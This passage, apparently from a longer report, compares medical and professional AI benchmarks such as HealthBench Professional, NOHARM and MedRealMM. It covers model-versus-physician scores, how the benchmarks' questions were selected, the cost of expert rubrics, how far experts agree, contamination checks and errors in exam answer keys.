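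Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, according to a chart from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them, although replies that physicians wrote alone scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians.

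The original HealthBench now does little to separate models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, tested it on eight models, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to the much weaker Grok 4.3. The index left HealthBench out because the standard deviation of their scores was no more than four points. HealthBench did not meet the index's criterion for saturation, which required the top three models to score at least 85.

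HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, has 525 tasks in which a clinician asks a model for help. The tasks cover consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research. The model writes the next reply, and a grader model scores it using a rubric that physicians developed for that task. The final score adjusts for length, so a model can't gain as much by writing more.

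At launch, OpenAI compared several models with physicians who had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who wrote the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
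| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with tools such as medical literature search, outscored physicians by 15 points. The ordinary GPT-5.4 outscored them by only about four points, Gemini matched them, and Grok scored lower. The clinical version's 11-point gain over GPT-5.4 fits with NOHARM, where tools that search medical sources also did best. But OpenAI developed both the product and the test, and the score does not show which part of the product made the difference.

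### Newer scores on HealthBench Professional

The researchers behind *InclusionMed* ran all 525 tasks again in late 2026, eight times per model, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. They break the scores down by type of work. These five models show the range among the ten that ranked highest in the index:

| Model | Assessment and diagnosis | Treatment | Information-gathering criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
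| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 71.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.9 | 34.3 | 57.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on every type of work, so its overall score must be higher than the 59.0 the specialised product scored at launch. Six of the ten models scored above the physicians' 43.7 on all five types of work. The physicians' score still comes from OpenAI's original comparison, since nobody repeated that part.

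All ten models did worse on treatment than on diagnosis. This matters for the choice of benchmark, because many exam questions ask for a diagnosis.

Gathering information was again a weak point. Seven of the ten models met their lowest share of criteria in this area, and the median was 66%, compared with 78% for communication. The best models are improving at gathering information, but they are still better at explaining things than at asking questions.

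Averages can hide large differences between specialties. Psychiatry had the lowest median of the six named specialties, and neither the models nor the treating doctors scored above 40% in psychiatry on MedRealMM. But on the psychiatric tasks in HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2, higher than its score in internal medicine, while Qwen3.8 Max scored 23.0. So psychiatry is harder for some models than for others, and the low scores on MedRealMM may partly reflect how its rubrics score psychiatric conversations.

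### Why do models beat physicians on one benchmark and trail them on another?

The physicians in these comparisons worked under different conditions, and the criteria used to judge them had different origins.

| Benchmark | Physicians | Starting point for the criteria | Who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | Generalists answering questions meant for specialists | Actions suggested by eight models | Leading models |
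| MedRealMM, all cases | Treating doctors at work | The treating doctor's reply | Physicians, narrowly |
| MedRealMM, 200 cases | Physicians with ample time | The treating doctor's reply | Physicians, by nine points |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians with unlimited time and the web | Rubrics developed by physicians | Most models |

Time pressure can't explain the conflict, because the hurried doctors on the Chinese platform kept up with the best model, while doctors with unlimited time lost on HealthBench Professional. More time did help within MedRealMM, where it raised doctors' scores by about ten points.

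The physicians' level of expertise explains part of the NOHARM result. They were generalists, and the cases were difficult enough that generalists had referred them to specialists. In a randomized study of 101 generalists, even those helped by GPT-5.4 scored below leading models working alone. This doesn't show that models would outperform the specialists who normally answer such questions and whose judgement defined the correct answers.

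In MedRealMM, the penalty for errors changes who scores higher on the same set of replies. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 beat the treating doctors if only the positive criteria count, but the doctors win when the negative criteria count too. Whether the model or the doctor is "better" therefore depends on how many points a wrong statement loses compared with how many a useful one earns, and no benchmark can settle that by measurement alone. A patient with nobody to check the advice should want a heavy penalty, while a specialist who will spot a bad suggestion at once may prefer a fuller list.

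The origin of the criteria probably affects scores too. A rubric that starts from the treating doctor's reply is likely to reward what that doctor thought important and unlikely to list the doctor's own statements as errors, which would fit the doctors' low number of errors on MedRealMM. Zhou and colleagues respond that physicians removed criteria that were too specific to the original reply, and that the grader never sees that reply. Their 200-case sample is also evidence against a large advantage, because physicians with ample time scored ten points higher than the doctors whose replies had shaped the rubrics. The rubrics may still favour the way doctors write in general.

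The opposite bias could affect NOHARM. Its actions came from lists written by models, and specialists then judged which ones were appropriate. If models tend to suggest sensible actions that doctors seldom write down, such as routine advice on follow-up, a doctor who leaves them out scores lower on recall. The specialists' ratings ensure that these actions are medically sound, but not that a good doctor would have mentioned them.

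Physicians developed the rubrics for HealthBench Professional, but they may have had model replies in mind. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how physicians review example replies from models and how their comments become rubrics and other criteria. Someone who has just read a long, well-organised reply may come to expect other replies to include everything in it.

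Differences in length can affect scores in a similar way. A rubric with a dozen criteria favours answers long enough to meet them all, and a doctor used to answering colleagues in three sentences will miss some. HealthBench Professional corrects for length, and MedRealMM sets a length limit that the platform's doctors work within every day. NOHARM's main score does neither, but the order of the models hardly changed when Wu and colleagues added a penalty for long replies.

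The tasks in HealthBench Professional also favour language models more than those in MedRealMM do. They include drafting documents and summarising research, which models do quickly and well, while MedRealMM requires the doctor to read a blurred photograph, work out what a patient means and decide what to ask next. However, about a third of the HealthBench Professional examples came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI gave difficult conversations extra weight. Both choices should have lowered the models' scores, so they can't explain why the models won.

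OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and tested its own models on it. JD Health, whose staff helped to build MedRealMM, tested models against doctors on its own platform. The later run for *InclusionMed* makes simple misreporting by OpenAI unlikely, but it used the same rubrics and an OpenAI grader. NOHARM, which OpenAI did not build, provides better evidence. OpenAI's models also received the highest ratings among general models there, even from graders made by Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's models are therefore probably strong on doctors' written questions, but GPT-5.5 came last of the five models in MedRealMM's 200-case sample.

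OpenAI also ran a comparison without rubrics. Physicians wrote replies to health conversations, again with unlimited time and web access, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians for accuracy, completeness and communication, among other qualities. It also found that the model failed to ask for needed context less often than the physicians did. This finding is hard to reconcile with the history-taking results on MedRealMM, although the languages, patients and model versions differed. Physicians may also ask fewer questions when writing for a study than when a patient is waiting to answer.

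The results indicate that when a written question contains most of the facts, the best models now give fuller advice than generalist physicians do, and probably better advice. The evidence is weaker for conversations in which the patient has not yet supplied the facts. Physicians still had an advantage in such conversations in the one benchmark that used real patient messages and images.

The physicians' advantage may already have shrunk. MedRealMM has only been run on models up to the generation of Claude Opus 4.7, which trailed the unhurried physicians by nine points. Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 on HealthBench Professional at launch, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 58.4 on every type of work in the later run, more than 11 points higher. HealthBench Professional tests clinicians' questions and MedRealMM tests patients' messages, so this gain may not carry over, and only a new run of MedRealMM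 can show whether the physicians are still ahead. That run would be more convincing if the physicians and models had the same length limit and the rubric writers had seen neither side's replies.

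## Whose questions do real consultations represent?

The medical benchmarks disagree partly because they contain different people's questions. The man with tingling fingers sent his clinic a message without a photograph, so his message would not appear in MedRealMM, which requires one. If his family doctor wrote to a specialist about him, the case could enter NOHARM, but only if the letter had enough detail and the specialist worked in one of the ten fields it covers.

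### From an archive to a test

| Benchmark | Who asks | What the researchers kept | What shapes the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | Mostly home gardeners and smallholders | 37,512 of about 218,000 exchanges | Confident, complete expert replies; every organism at least once |
| NOHARM | Primary care doctors at Stanford | 100 of 4,356 written consultations | Ten cases from each of ten specialties |
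| MedRealMM | Patients of a Chinese internet hospital | 5,620 consultations | An image in every case; limits on busy departments |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians using a chatbot | 525 tasks | Extra weight for difficult conversations; about a third are attempts to make models fail |

Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on MIRAGE is weak evidence about advice for commercial farms because of who uses Ask Extension. The exchanges that were kept make up about one in six of 218,000, or about one in eight of the 285,393 counted in an appendix, a total that includes conversations with several turns.

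GPT-4o-mini did much of the filtering and probably discarded some good exchanges. On 111 hand-labelled conversations, one version of the filter caught 96% of the unsatisfactory replies, but 22% of the replies it flagged were satisfactory.

Dongre and colleagues tried to preserve each category's share of the questions when they split the data into test and training sets, but they also wanted every organism to appear in the test, and these two aims conflict. By their counts, plant identification makes up 27% of the standard questions in the seven categories but 32% of the standard test.

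For NOHARM, three physicians read randomly chosen consultations from ten of the busiest specialties, looking for 10 to 20 per specialty with enough detail and clinical importance, and found 149 candidates. They may have left many of the 4,356 consultations unread, so the share not chosen is not a rejection rate. The physicians altered details for privacy, and specialists then had to approve each case. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details.

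Wu and colleagues say their cases preserve the uncertainty and missing context of real questions, but they concede that the added details may have improved the scores of both models and doctors. The final cases are therefore probably clearer than the average message to a specialist. Most are also puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or to simple visits to a family doctor.

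MedRealMM draws its cases from JD Health, which handled more than 490,000 consultations a day in 2024, so the benchmark equals about 1% of one day's consultations. Zhou and colleagues dropped conversations with fewer than 5 or more than 30 turns. Dermatology, internal medicine and paediatrics dominate the platform, so they capped the number of cases from busy departments and took extra cases from rare ones. They also removed every case whose diagnosis depended on a photograph of the patient's full face, because masking the face would have destroyed the evidence. Skin conditions that appear mainly on the face may therefore be rarer in the benchmark than on the platform.

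Zhou and colleagues note that another recent benchmark, LiveMedBench, takes its questions from public medical forums and discards every thread that contains an image. Both benchmarks use real patients' questions, but no question can qualify for both.

HealthBench Professional's scores are hard to interpret as success rates in everyday use, because it selects questions that are harder on average than clinicians' everyday requests. A model that scores 60 does not necessarily handle 40% of those everyday requests badly. Deliberate attacks can also favour some models over others, because questions that physicians chose to defeat one company's model may be easier for a competitor's model with different weaknesses.

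### Even coverage or real demand?

Covering every kind of problem evenly, as AgMMU does, changes a model's average score. It can also change which model comes first. Suppose that a clinic receives nine questions about skin for every question about the heart, and tests two models (all the numbers are invented):

| | Skin questions | Heart questions | Average with equal weights | Average weighted by demand |
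|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 65% | 69% |

Model B scores higher than Model A on a balanced test but lower on one that matches the clinic's demand. The models tie when two-thirds of the questions are about skin, because A's 10-point lead on skin questions then offsets its 20-point deficit on heart questions. A leads when the share of skin questions is higher.

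The clinic should not automatically choose Model A, since a wrong answer about chest pain can do far more harm than a wrong answer about a rash. If an error on a heart question counts more than 4.5 times as much as an error on a skin question, Model B is the better choice even at this clinic. The right weights combine how often a problem occurs with how much harm an error would do, and usage records show only how often it occurs.

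Even coverage also gives more precise scores for less common categories. A 100-question test that matched the clinic's demand would include about ten heart questions, and Model B's 60% score on them would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. With 50 heart questions, the margin would shrink to about 14 points. A sensible compromise is to sample evenly and publish the score for each category, so that every clinic can apply its own weights.

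Reweighting can correct the balance between categories, but not a biased selection within a category. JD Health could weight MedRealMM's departments by their real traffic, but the dermatology score would still come only from patients who sent a picture. Reweighting the specialties in HealthBench Professional would not make it represent an ordinary workload either, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations within them.

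### How benchmark questions compare with real use

To apply such weights, researchers need to know what people ask, but they have only partial records of it. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify most of the questions in six public health benchmarks. They analysed 18,707 questions from the general public and compared the mix of questions with a national survey of visits to US doctors' offices.

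| Reason for asking or visiting | Benchmark questions | Office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

The gap in chronic care is large, but office visits are an imperfect guide to what people ask a chatbot. Someone with high blood pressure may have to see a doctor to renew a prescription, which ChatGPT can't do. Rajkomar and colleagues observe that the public tends to ask about symptoms and managing their own health. The table is good evidence that the benchmarks barely test the care of long-term illness, but it is weaker evidence of how often they should test it.

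The study also found that only 4.6% of the questions concerned people over 65. That figure is probably too low because the classifier relied on clues in the text. A 70-year-old who asks about knee pain without giving an age would count as an ordinary adult.

Of the 73 questions that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 came from MedRedQA, a collection of posts to an online forum where physicians reply, although MedRedQA supplied only about a quarter of the questions collected. Only nine came from the group of benchmarks that includes HealthBench's simulated conversations. Real posts can therefore contain serious problems that invented conversations seldom cover.

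*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared ClimaQA, a benchmark that models generated from textbooks, with about 6,000 climate questions from three collections of users' conversations with language models. Atmospheric science's share of ClimaQA was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of users' questions. Users asked much more about policy and the energy transition, and they more often wanted advice or help with writing. Even within atmospheric science, the benchmark had more requests for facts and shorter expected answers, so the choice of topic does not explain the whole difference.

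The same study supports testing models on older consultation archives, as MIRAGE and NOHARM do, even though people originally sent those questions to other people. It found that questions posted to climate forums on Reddit resembled questions put to language models in topic, purpose and expected form of answer. But Liu and colleagues compared only broad labels and looked only at the opening message of each chat. People may include more detail for a specialist who will answer in two days than for a chatbot that answers at once, and these labels would not show the difference.

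*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) finds that public collections of chatbot prompts overrepresent the work of software developers. In one dataset from Anthropic, nearly two-thirds of the most-used prompts concerned technical assistance. A benchmark with the same proportions would represent the questions of early, technical users better than those of patients or farmers.

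### Invented by experts or collected from users

Some benchmarks contain questions written to resemble real use. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote all the user messages for the 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Usage data from Scale Showdown, a service that compares chatbots, inspired the first list of topics, which the researchers and professionals then adjusted to balance realism with difficulty. The professionals wrote questions that clients bring to them or that they or their colleagues would care about, and the researchers discouraged exam-like questions.

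This method avoids most privacy problems and lets an expert build a question around a known difficulty, but the questions reflect what professionals think people ask. The user is an expert in 74% of the finance tasks and 53% of the law tasks. The researchers encouraged the writers to hint at the country or state whose law applies, which makes grading less subjective. A tenant who wants to know whether the landlord can keep a deposit may not realise that the answer depends on the state, and so may not mention it.

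*OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to collecting the questions people ask. Of its 1,267 Chinese items, 79% are questions that users had posted or typed on sites and apps such as Baidu, Rednote and Zhihu. Models generated the rest from news reports and other documents. Some of these are puzzles that require several searches, such as naming the 2004 film by the director of a certain television series.

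A model also filtered the users' own questions, keeping only those with a clear subject and an explicit purpose and excluding creative writing and requests for code. Three models then labelled each remaining question by topic and purpose, and the researchers dropped any question on which no two models agreed. Questions that are hard to classify are often vague, so this step probably removed more of the unclear requests that make real consultations difficult.

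PRBench misses underspecified questions because its experts know which facts matter and tend to include them, while OmniBench misses them because its filters reject questions whose purpose is unclear. OmniBench is still better evidence of which subjects people ask about, at least on those Chinese services. PRBench is more useful for testing models on difficult professional problems, because ordinary users' questions might be too easy to separate the best models.

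### Consultations in law

Legal researchers often reconstruct consultations from court judgments, because courts publish their judgments and clients' conversations with lawyers are private. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 432 Chinese civil judgments, 12 for each of 36 kinds of dispute. Models turned each judgment into two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one without facts crucial to the dispute. Two legal experts corrected the results.

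Zhang and colleagues tested what people leave out when they describe a legal case. Eight law students and eight other students read about a case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. Their messages were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key details and the other students included 68.1%. People with a real dispute know their own case far better than these students did, but they may also hide facts that hurt it, so 68.1% is not an estimate for real clients.

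The models' predictions of the court's verdict were on average about 24% worse, in relative terms, when a conversation lacked crucial facts than when it was complete, even though the models could ask a simulated client for more information. A benchmark that fills in the facts missing from clients' questions would therefore overstate how useful models are to clients who leave things out.

Two related benchmarks add the confusion by hand. *DLawBench* (2026) draws on 461 Chinese and US court opinions and separates what the client believes from what the court accepted as fact. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts real cases, deliberately adding vague wording and emotional accounts and leaving out facts. For example, a client might claim to have been "defrauded" when the facts do not meet the legal definition of fraud.

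Court judgments cover only some legal problems. They exclude people who settled, gave up or learned from a lawyer that they had no case. Those people also need legal advice, and a good answer might save them from going to court.

Researchers who build legal benchmarks from real enquiries also edit them. According to *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025), most of the civil questions in its benchmark, LegalHalBench, come from a law firm's telephone and online enquiries. The researchers dropped questions shorter than 20 words and rephrased unclear ones so that a model could answer them. *LexRAG* (2025) takes opening questions from legal consultation websites, but legal experts wrote the rest of each conversation. The conversations therefore lack the clients' own reactions to advice, including any misunderstanding a lawyer would have had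 to correct.

### Old questions and private records

Contamination is a risk for tests built from public forums, such as *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and physicians' replies. MIRAGE's exchanges go back to 2012, and Dongre and colleagues have published the dataset. For the clarify-or-respond task, they planned to release only the test inputs and withhold the original conversations. Withholding a conversation offers little protection if it is already in a model's training data. However, even GPT-4.1 failed to name most of the organisms and diseases, so it cannot have simply memorised the answers.

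OmniBench regularly collects new questions, including weekly questions about the news, to avoid testing models on questions that were in their training data. But scores from March and September then come from different tests, so a change between them may reflect the questions rather than the models.

Private records reduce the risk at the source, as Zhou and colleagues argue for MedRealMM, but outsiders cannot fully check them. JD Health does not share the original conversations, and NOHARM's physicians changed their cases so that nobody could match them to a patient. Other researchers must therefore trust that the editing left the medical problem intact. The protection also weakens once researchers release a dataset, as Zhou and colleagues plan to do under a data use agreement.

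Because NOHARM is split into public and private cases, researchers can look for contamination directly. Models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95, which shows that models that do well on the public cases also do well on the private ones. But the correlation would be the same if every model had gained ten points on the public cases. The gap between a model's two scores is more informative, and it was obvious in the two systems that Wu and colleagues had deliberately given the public answers.

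Those two systems were extreme examples. A model trained only once on a few of the cases, among billions of other documents, would show a much smaller gap. With only 30 public and 70 private cases, such a gap could easily be due to chance. For example, if a model's scores on single cases had a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap below about 0.09 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The timing also limits what the test can show so far. Wu and colleagues released the public cases on 16 June 2026 and ran their automated tests in May and June, so most of the models had probably finished training before the cases appeared. Neither set was likely to be in the training data, so the similar scores mainly show that the two sets are about equally hard. This makes the scores a useful baseline for models trained later, provided that the private cases stay private. Testing a system sends those cases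 to its maker's servers, so Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the clinical search tools not to retain them.

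## What does an expert-written standard cost, and how far do experts agree?

Replacing a leaked test case is expensive because it takes expert time. To turn the story of the man with tingling fingers into a multiple-choice question, a doctor has to write the case, a correct option and three plausible distractors, and a colleague has to check that only one option is right. A consultation benchmark already has the man's message and needs no distractors, but experts have to decide what a good reply would include, how much each part matters and which advice would be dangerous, and then settle their disagreements. Both kinds of test cost more if experts also answer the questions for comparison with the models.

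### Where the hours go

Few teams publish how long this work took. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 experts spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking science and engineering problems that university instructors had already used in their courses. That is about 2.1 hours for each of the 449 problems they kept, including time spent on rejected ones. The total excludes the instructors' time.

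Writing a case from scratch takes much longer than writing a rubric for a recorded appointment. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with a reference answer and 30 criteria. Physicians either invented the cases or adapted real ones. The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) mainly had to write rubrics, because they worked from recorded appointments.

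| Benchmark | What the experts did | Reported effort | Effort per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom Final Exam | Screened, revised and checked existing problems | 945 hours for 449 problems | 2.1 hours |
| ClinConsensus | Wrote and checked cases and their criteria | 8–16 hours of writing and 2–4 of checking per case | 10–20 hours |
| Shah and colleagues | Compared notes of appointments and wrote rubrics | 919 hours for 823 cases | 1.1 hours |
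| PRBench (law and finance) | Wrote questions and rubrics | 19,356 criteria for 1,100 conversations | 17.6 criteria |
| NOHARM | Rated possible actions | 12,747 ratings for 100 cases | 127 ratings |
| HealthBench | Wrote rubrics | 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations | 9.7 criteria |

The last three rows give numbers of work items, not hours. If each NOHARM rating took 30 seconds (an invented figure), the ratings alone would take about an hour per case. Choosing and rewriting the cases would take additional time.

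Published costs in money are even rarer, and hard to use. Zheng and colleagues estimate that ClinConsensus cost around 1.6 million yuan to build, or about $230,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, and call this an order-of-magnitude figure. Their estimates of hours per case add up to between 35,000 and 40,000 hours, which would mean pay of about $6 an hour. Either the hours are too high or the sum leaves out part of the physicians' pay. At the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume for American clinicians, the same work would cost $3.5 million to $4 million.

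### Why a consultation archive saves only part of the work

The expert replies in an archive have already been written and paid for by someone else. But the expert wrote each one to help one person. A nurse who knows the man with tingling fingers might write only "Come in for a blood test this afternoon." That is a good reply, but it makes a poor expert standard because a grader can't tell from it whether calling the surgical team would be just as good, how serious it would be to leave out the emergency symptoms, or whether waiting for the next appointment would be dangerous.

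Reviewers made changes to 61% of NOHARM's cases. Some changes added tests or acceptable alternatives that the original specialist's reply had not mentioned. Others made the advice less specific to one hospital, and Wu and colleagues chose reviewers from different institutions for that reason. The archive supplied the question and a first draft of the answer, but experts still had to produce the 127 ratings per case. MIRAGE avoided much of this work by having models edit the experts' replies, so the models partly wrote its expert standard.

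Once experts have written a rubric, a model grader can apply it to any number of replies. Shah and colleagues scored about 57,600 notes this way. At five minutes per note, clinicians would have needed about 4,800 hours to read them all, five times as long as they spent on the rubrics. The time saved increases with each new model tested.

### Can a model write the rubric?

Shah and colleagues also tried to save the clinicians' time. They worked with Hyperscribe, a program that turns the recording of an appointment into entries in the patient's record. Of their 823 cases, 736 came from real appointments and 87 were synthetic. Two clinicians worked on each case independently:

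1. The clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, then compared three to five notes that different versions of the program had written.
2. The clinician picked the best and the worst note and wrote a rubric, usually with about five criteria. Clinicians could start from a blank page or from a draft based on the case.
3. A model grader scored both notes three times with the rubric. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

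OpenAI's o3 then wrote one rubric per case from the same transcript and records, but its rubrics did not have to pass the test in step 3. For each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, the grader used both clinicians' rubrics and the model's to rank ten notes per case.

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs.

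If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics order 71% of pairs the same way and 29% the opposite way. The table gives the range of the median tau across versions.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

With the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. This was partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less than before. The median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, and it is hard to rank ten notes that are nearly all good.

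Shah and colleagues also infer from a slight rise in agreement between clinician and model that the model's rubrics improved. But o3 seems to have written its rubrics only once, so the change must have come from the notes. Perhaps the clinicians wrote criteria to catch faults they had seen in the notes they compared, and the later versions no longer had those faults.

A rubric written by a clinician cost about $29.50, based on 17.7 minutes at $100 an hour, while one written by a model cost about $0.02. The $29.50 is an average over all 3,108 accepted rubrics, but the comparison used only 1,646 of them, so each rubric used cost closer to $56.

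These results apply to note-taking, where everything the note should contain is in the transcript or the patient's record. A rubric for medical advice also has to include things nobody has mentioned yet. If the model that drafts the rubric leaves out low calcium, another model won't lose points for missing it, and omissions caused most of the severe errors on NOHARM. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

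Having experts correct a model's draft is a safer way to save time. In *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks from ByteDance, an expert first writes a reference answer and a model drafts grading criteria from it. An expert then rewrites the criteria and sets their weights, and another expert reviews them. Experts must also grade a sample reply to each task and explain their decisions to guide the model grader. This grading takes so much labour that the main results cover only 245 of the 1,346 tasks.

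### What do experts agree on?

Published agreement figures vary widely, largely because the experts did different tasks. The HealthBench figure below comes from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

| What the experts judged | Benchmark | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How appropriate an action is | NOHARM | 95.5% of actions rated within two points |
| Whether another expert's criterion is valid | PRBench | 93.9% |
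| Whether a reply meets a criterion | PRBench | Cohen's kappa 0.59 |
| Whether a reply meets a criterion | ClinConsensus | Macro-F1 0.71–0.84 |
| Whether a reply meets a criterion | HealthBench | Physicians split in 22.5% of cases |
| Which notes are better, using their own rubrics | Shah and colleagues | Kendall's tau 0.38–0.57 |

NOHARM's 95.5% agreement figure uses a generous definition of agreement. Wu and colleagues counted the three doctors as concordant if their highest and lowest ratings of an action were no more than two points apart on the nine-point scale. Ratings of 7 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although one doctor thinks omitting the action would do mild harm and the other thinks the harm would be severe. The figure is good evidence that the doctors agreed on what to do, but weak evidence that they agreed on how much each action matters.

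By a stricter measure, 84% of the actions had identical ratings or one rating that differed by a single point. Wu and colleagues had also dropped any case that a specialist reviewer did not approve, which probably removed some of the most disputed cases.

In PRBench, reviewers saw a finished criterion and marked whether they agreed with it. Accepting a reasonable point is easier than thinking of it independently. Even with 93.9% agreement, a reviewer would dispute about one of the 17 or 18 criteria in a typical conversation. When two experts judged whether replies met the criteria, Akyürek and colleagues found a kappa of 0.59, which is respectable but far from unanimous.

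ClinConsensus has the largest comparison of this kind. Two groups of physicians, one mostly residents (who are still in training) and the other mostly fully qualified attending physicians, each made 82,500 decisions about whether the same replies from 11 models met the criteria. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, was 0.77. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for criteria met and criteria not met. Random marking would give about 0.5, since the groups marked a little over half the criteria as met.

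Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the reply, from a low of about 0.71 for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to a high of 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2. Physicians often disagreed about replies that were plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital. One physician gives credit for the implied advice, while another wants it written down. Clearer instructions to graders could settle some of these cases without any change in medical opinion.

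### Why physicians split over the same reply

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians to find out where the disagreement in HealthBench comes from. Each case combined a conversation, a reply and one criterion, and usually had two graders. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed in 22.5%, which is better than chance but corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.4.

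Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from inconsistency that the same physician might show on another day. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement.

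Missing information had a clearer effect. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. When medical knowledge itself was uncertain, the odds were no higher than normal, apparently because physicians can agree that a reply should acknowledge the uncertainty. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying all of it would not produce a consensus.

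Adding missing facts to the cases in a consultation benchmark, as Wu and colleagues did, should make them easier to grade consistently, but it also makes them less like the messages people send. Physicians disagreed most, in 30% of cases, about replies in conversations that test whether a model seeks more context, so knowing when to ask is among the hardest skills to grade consistently.

### What a score means when competent experts differ

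Suppose a 20-point rubric for the man with tingling fingers gives four points for telling him to start calcium tablets at once, while an equally competent doctor would wait for the blood test. A reply that advises waiting can score at most 80%. If every rubric in a benchmark has a four-point item like this and the rubric writers are evenly divided on them, a model that always takes one side can average at most 90%, however good its advice is.

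A score of 100% is therefore a poor target, and it helps to know what other experts score. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the ClinConsensus cases and had a separate group grade the replies. The physicians met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. The 11 models met between 40% and 52% on the full benchmark, even though their main grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the physician graders. A score of 52% therefore doesn't mean that a model does half of what a doctor would do. The models' higher scores also don't show that their advice is better, because a list of 30 criteria may include much that a good doctor would leave unsaid.

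Random disagreement between physicians makes the verdict on any single reply unreliable, but it largely cancels out over thousands of cases, so it affects rankings less than habits the physicians share. For example, the general criteria behind the ClinConsensus rubrics favour Chinese guidelines over those of other countries, which makes sense for patients in China. A model could therefore lose points for advice that is sound by American standards, and two Chinese physicians might agree perfectly on the deduction.

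### Errors in exam answer keys

The answer key to a multiple-choice question gives one letter even when experts disagree, and sometimes that letter is wrong. The best-studied example among recent exams is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading. A secondary account, also called *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), reports lower rates of expert disagreement: 18% in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% overall.

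In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check the whole exam. They approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the exam was wrong.

A better estimate from their results is that about 26% of the text-only questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the changed questions and ten points across all text-only questions, which implies that share if the whole gain came from the changed questions. The figures for most of the other models give the same share. Some of the changes corrected notation, but wrong answers were the most common fault in the key.

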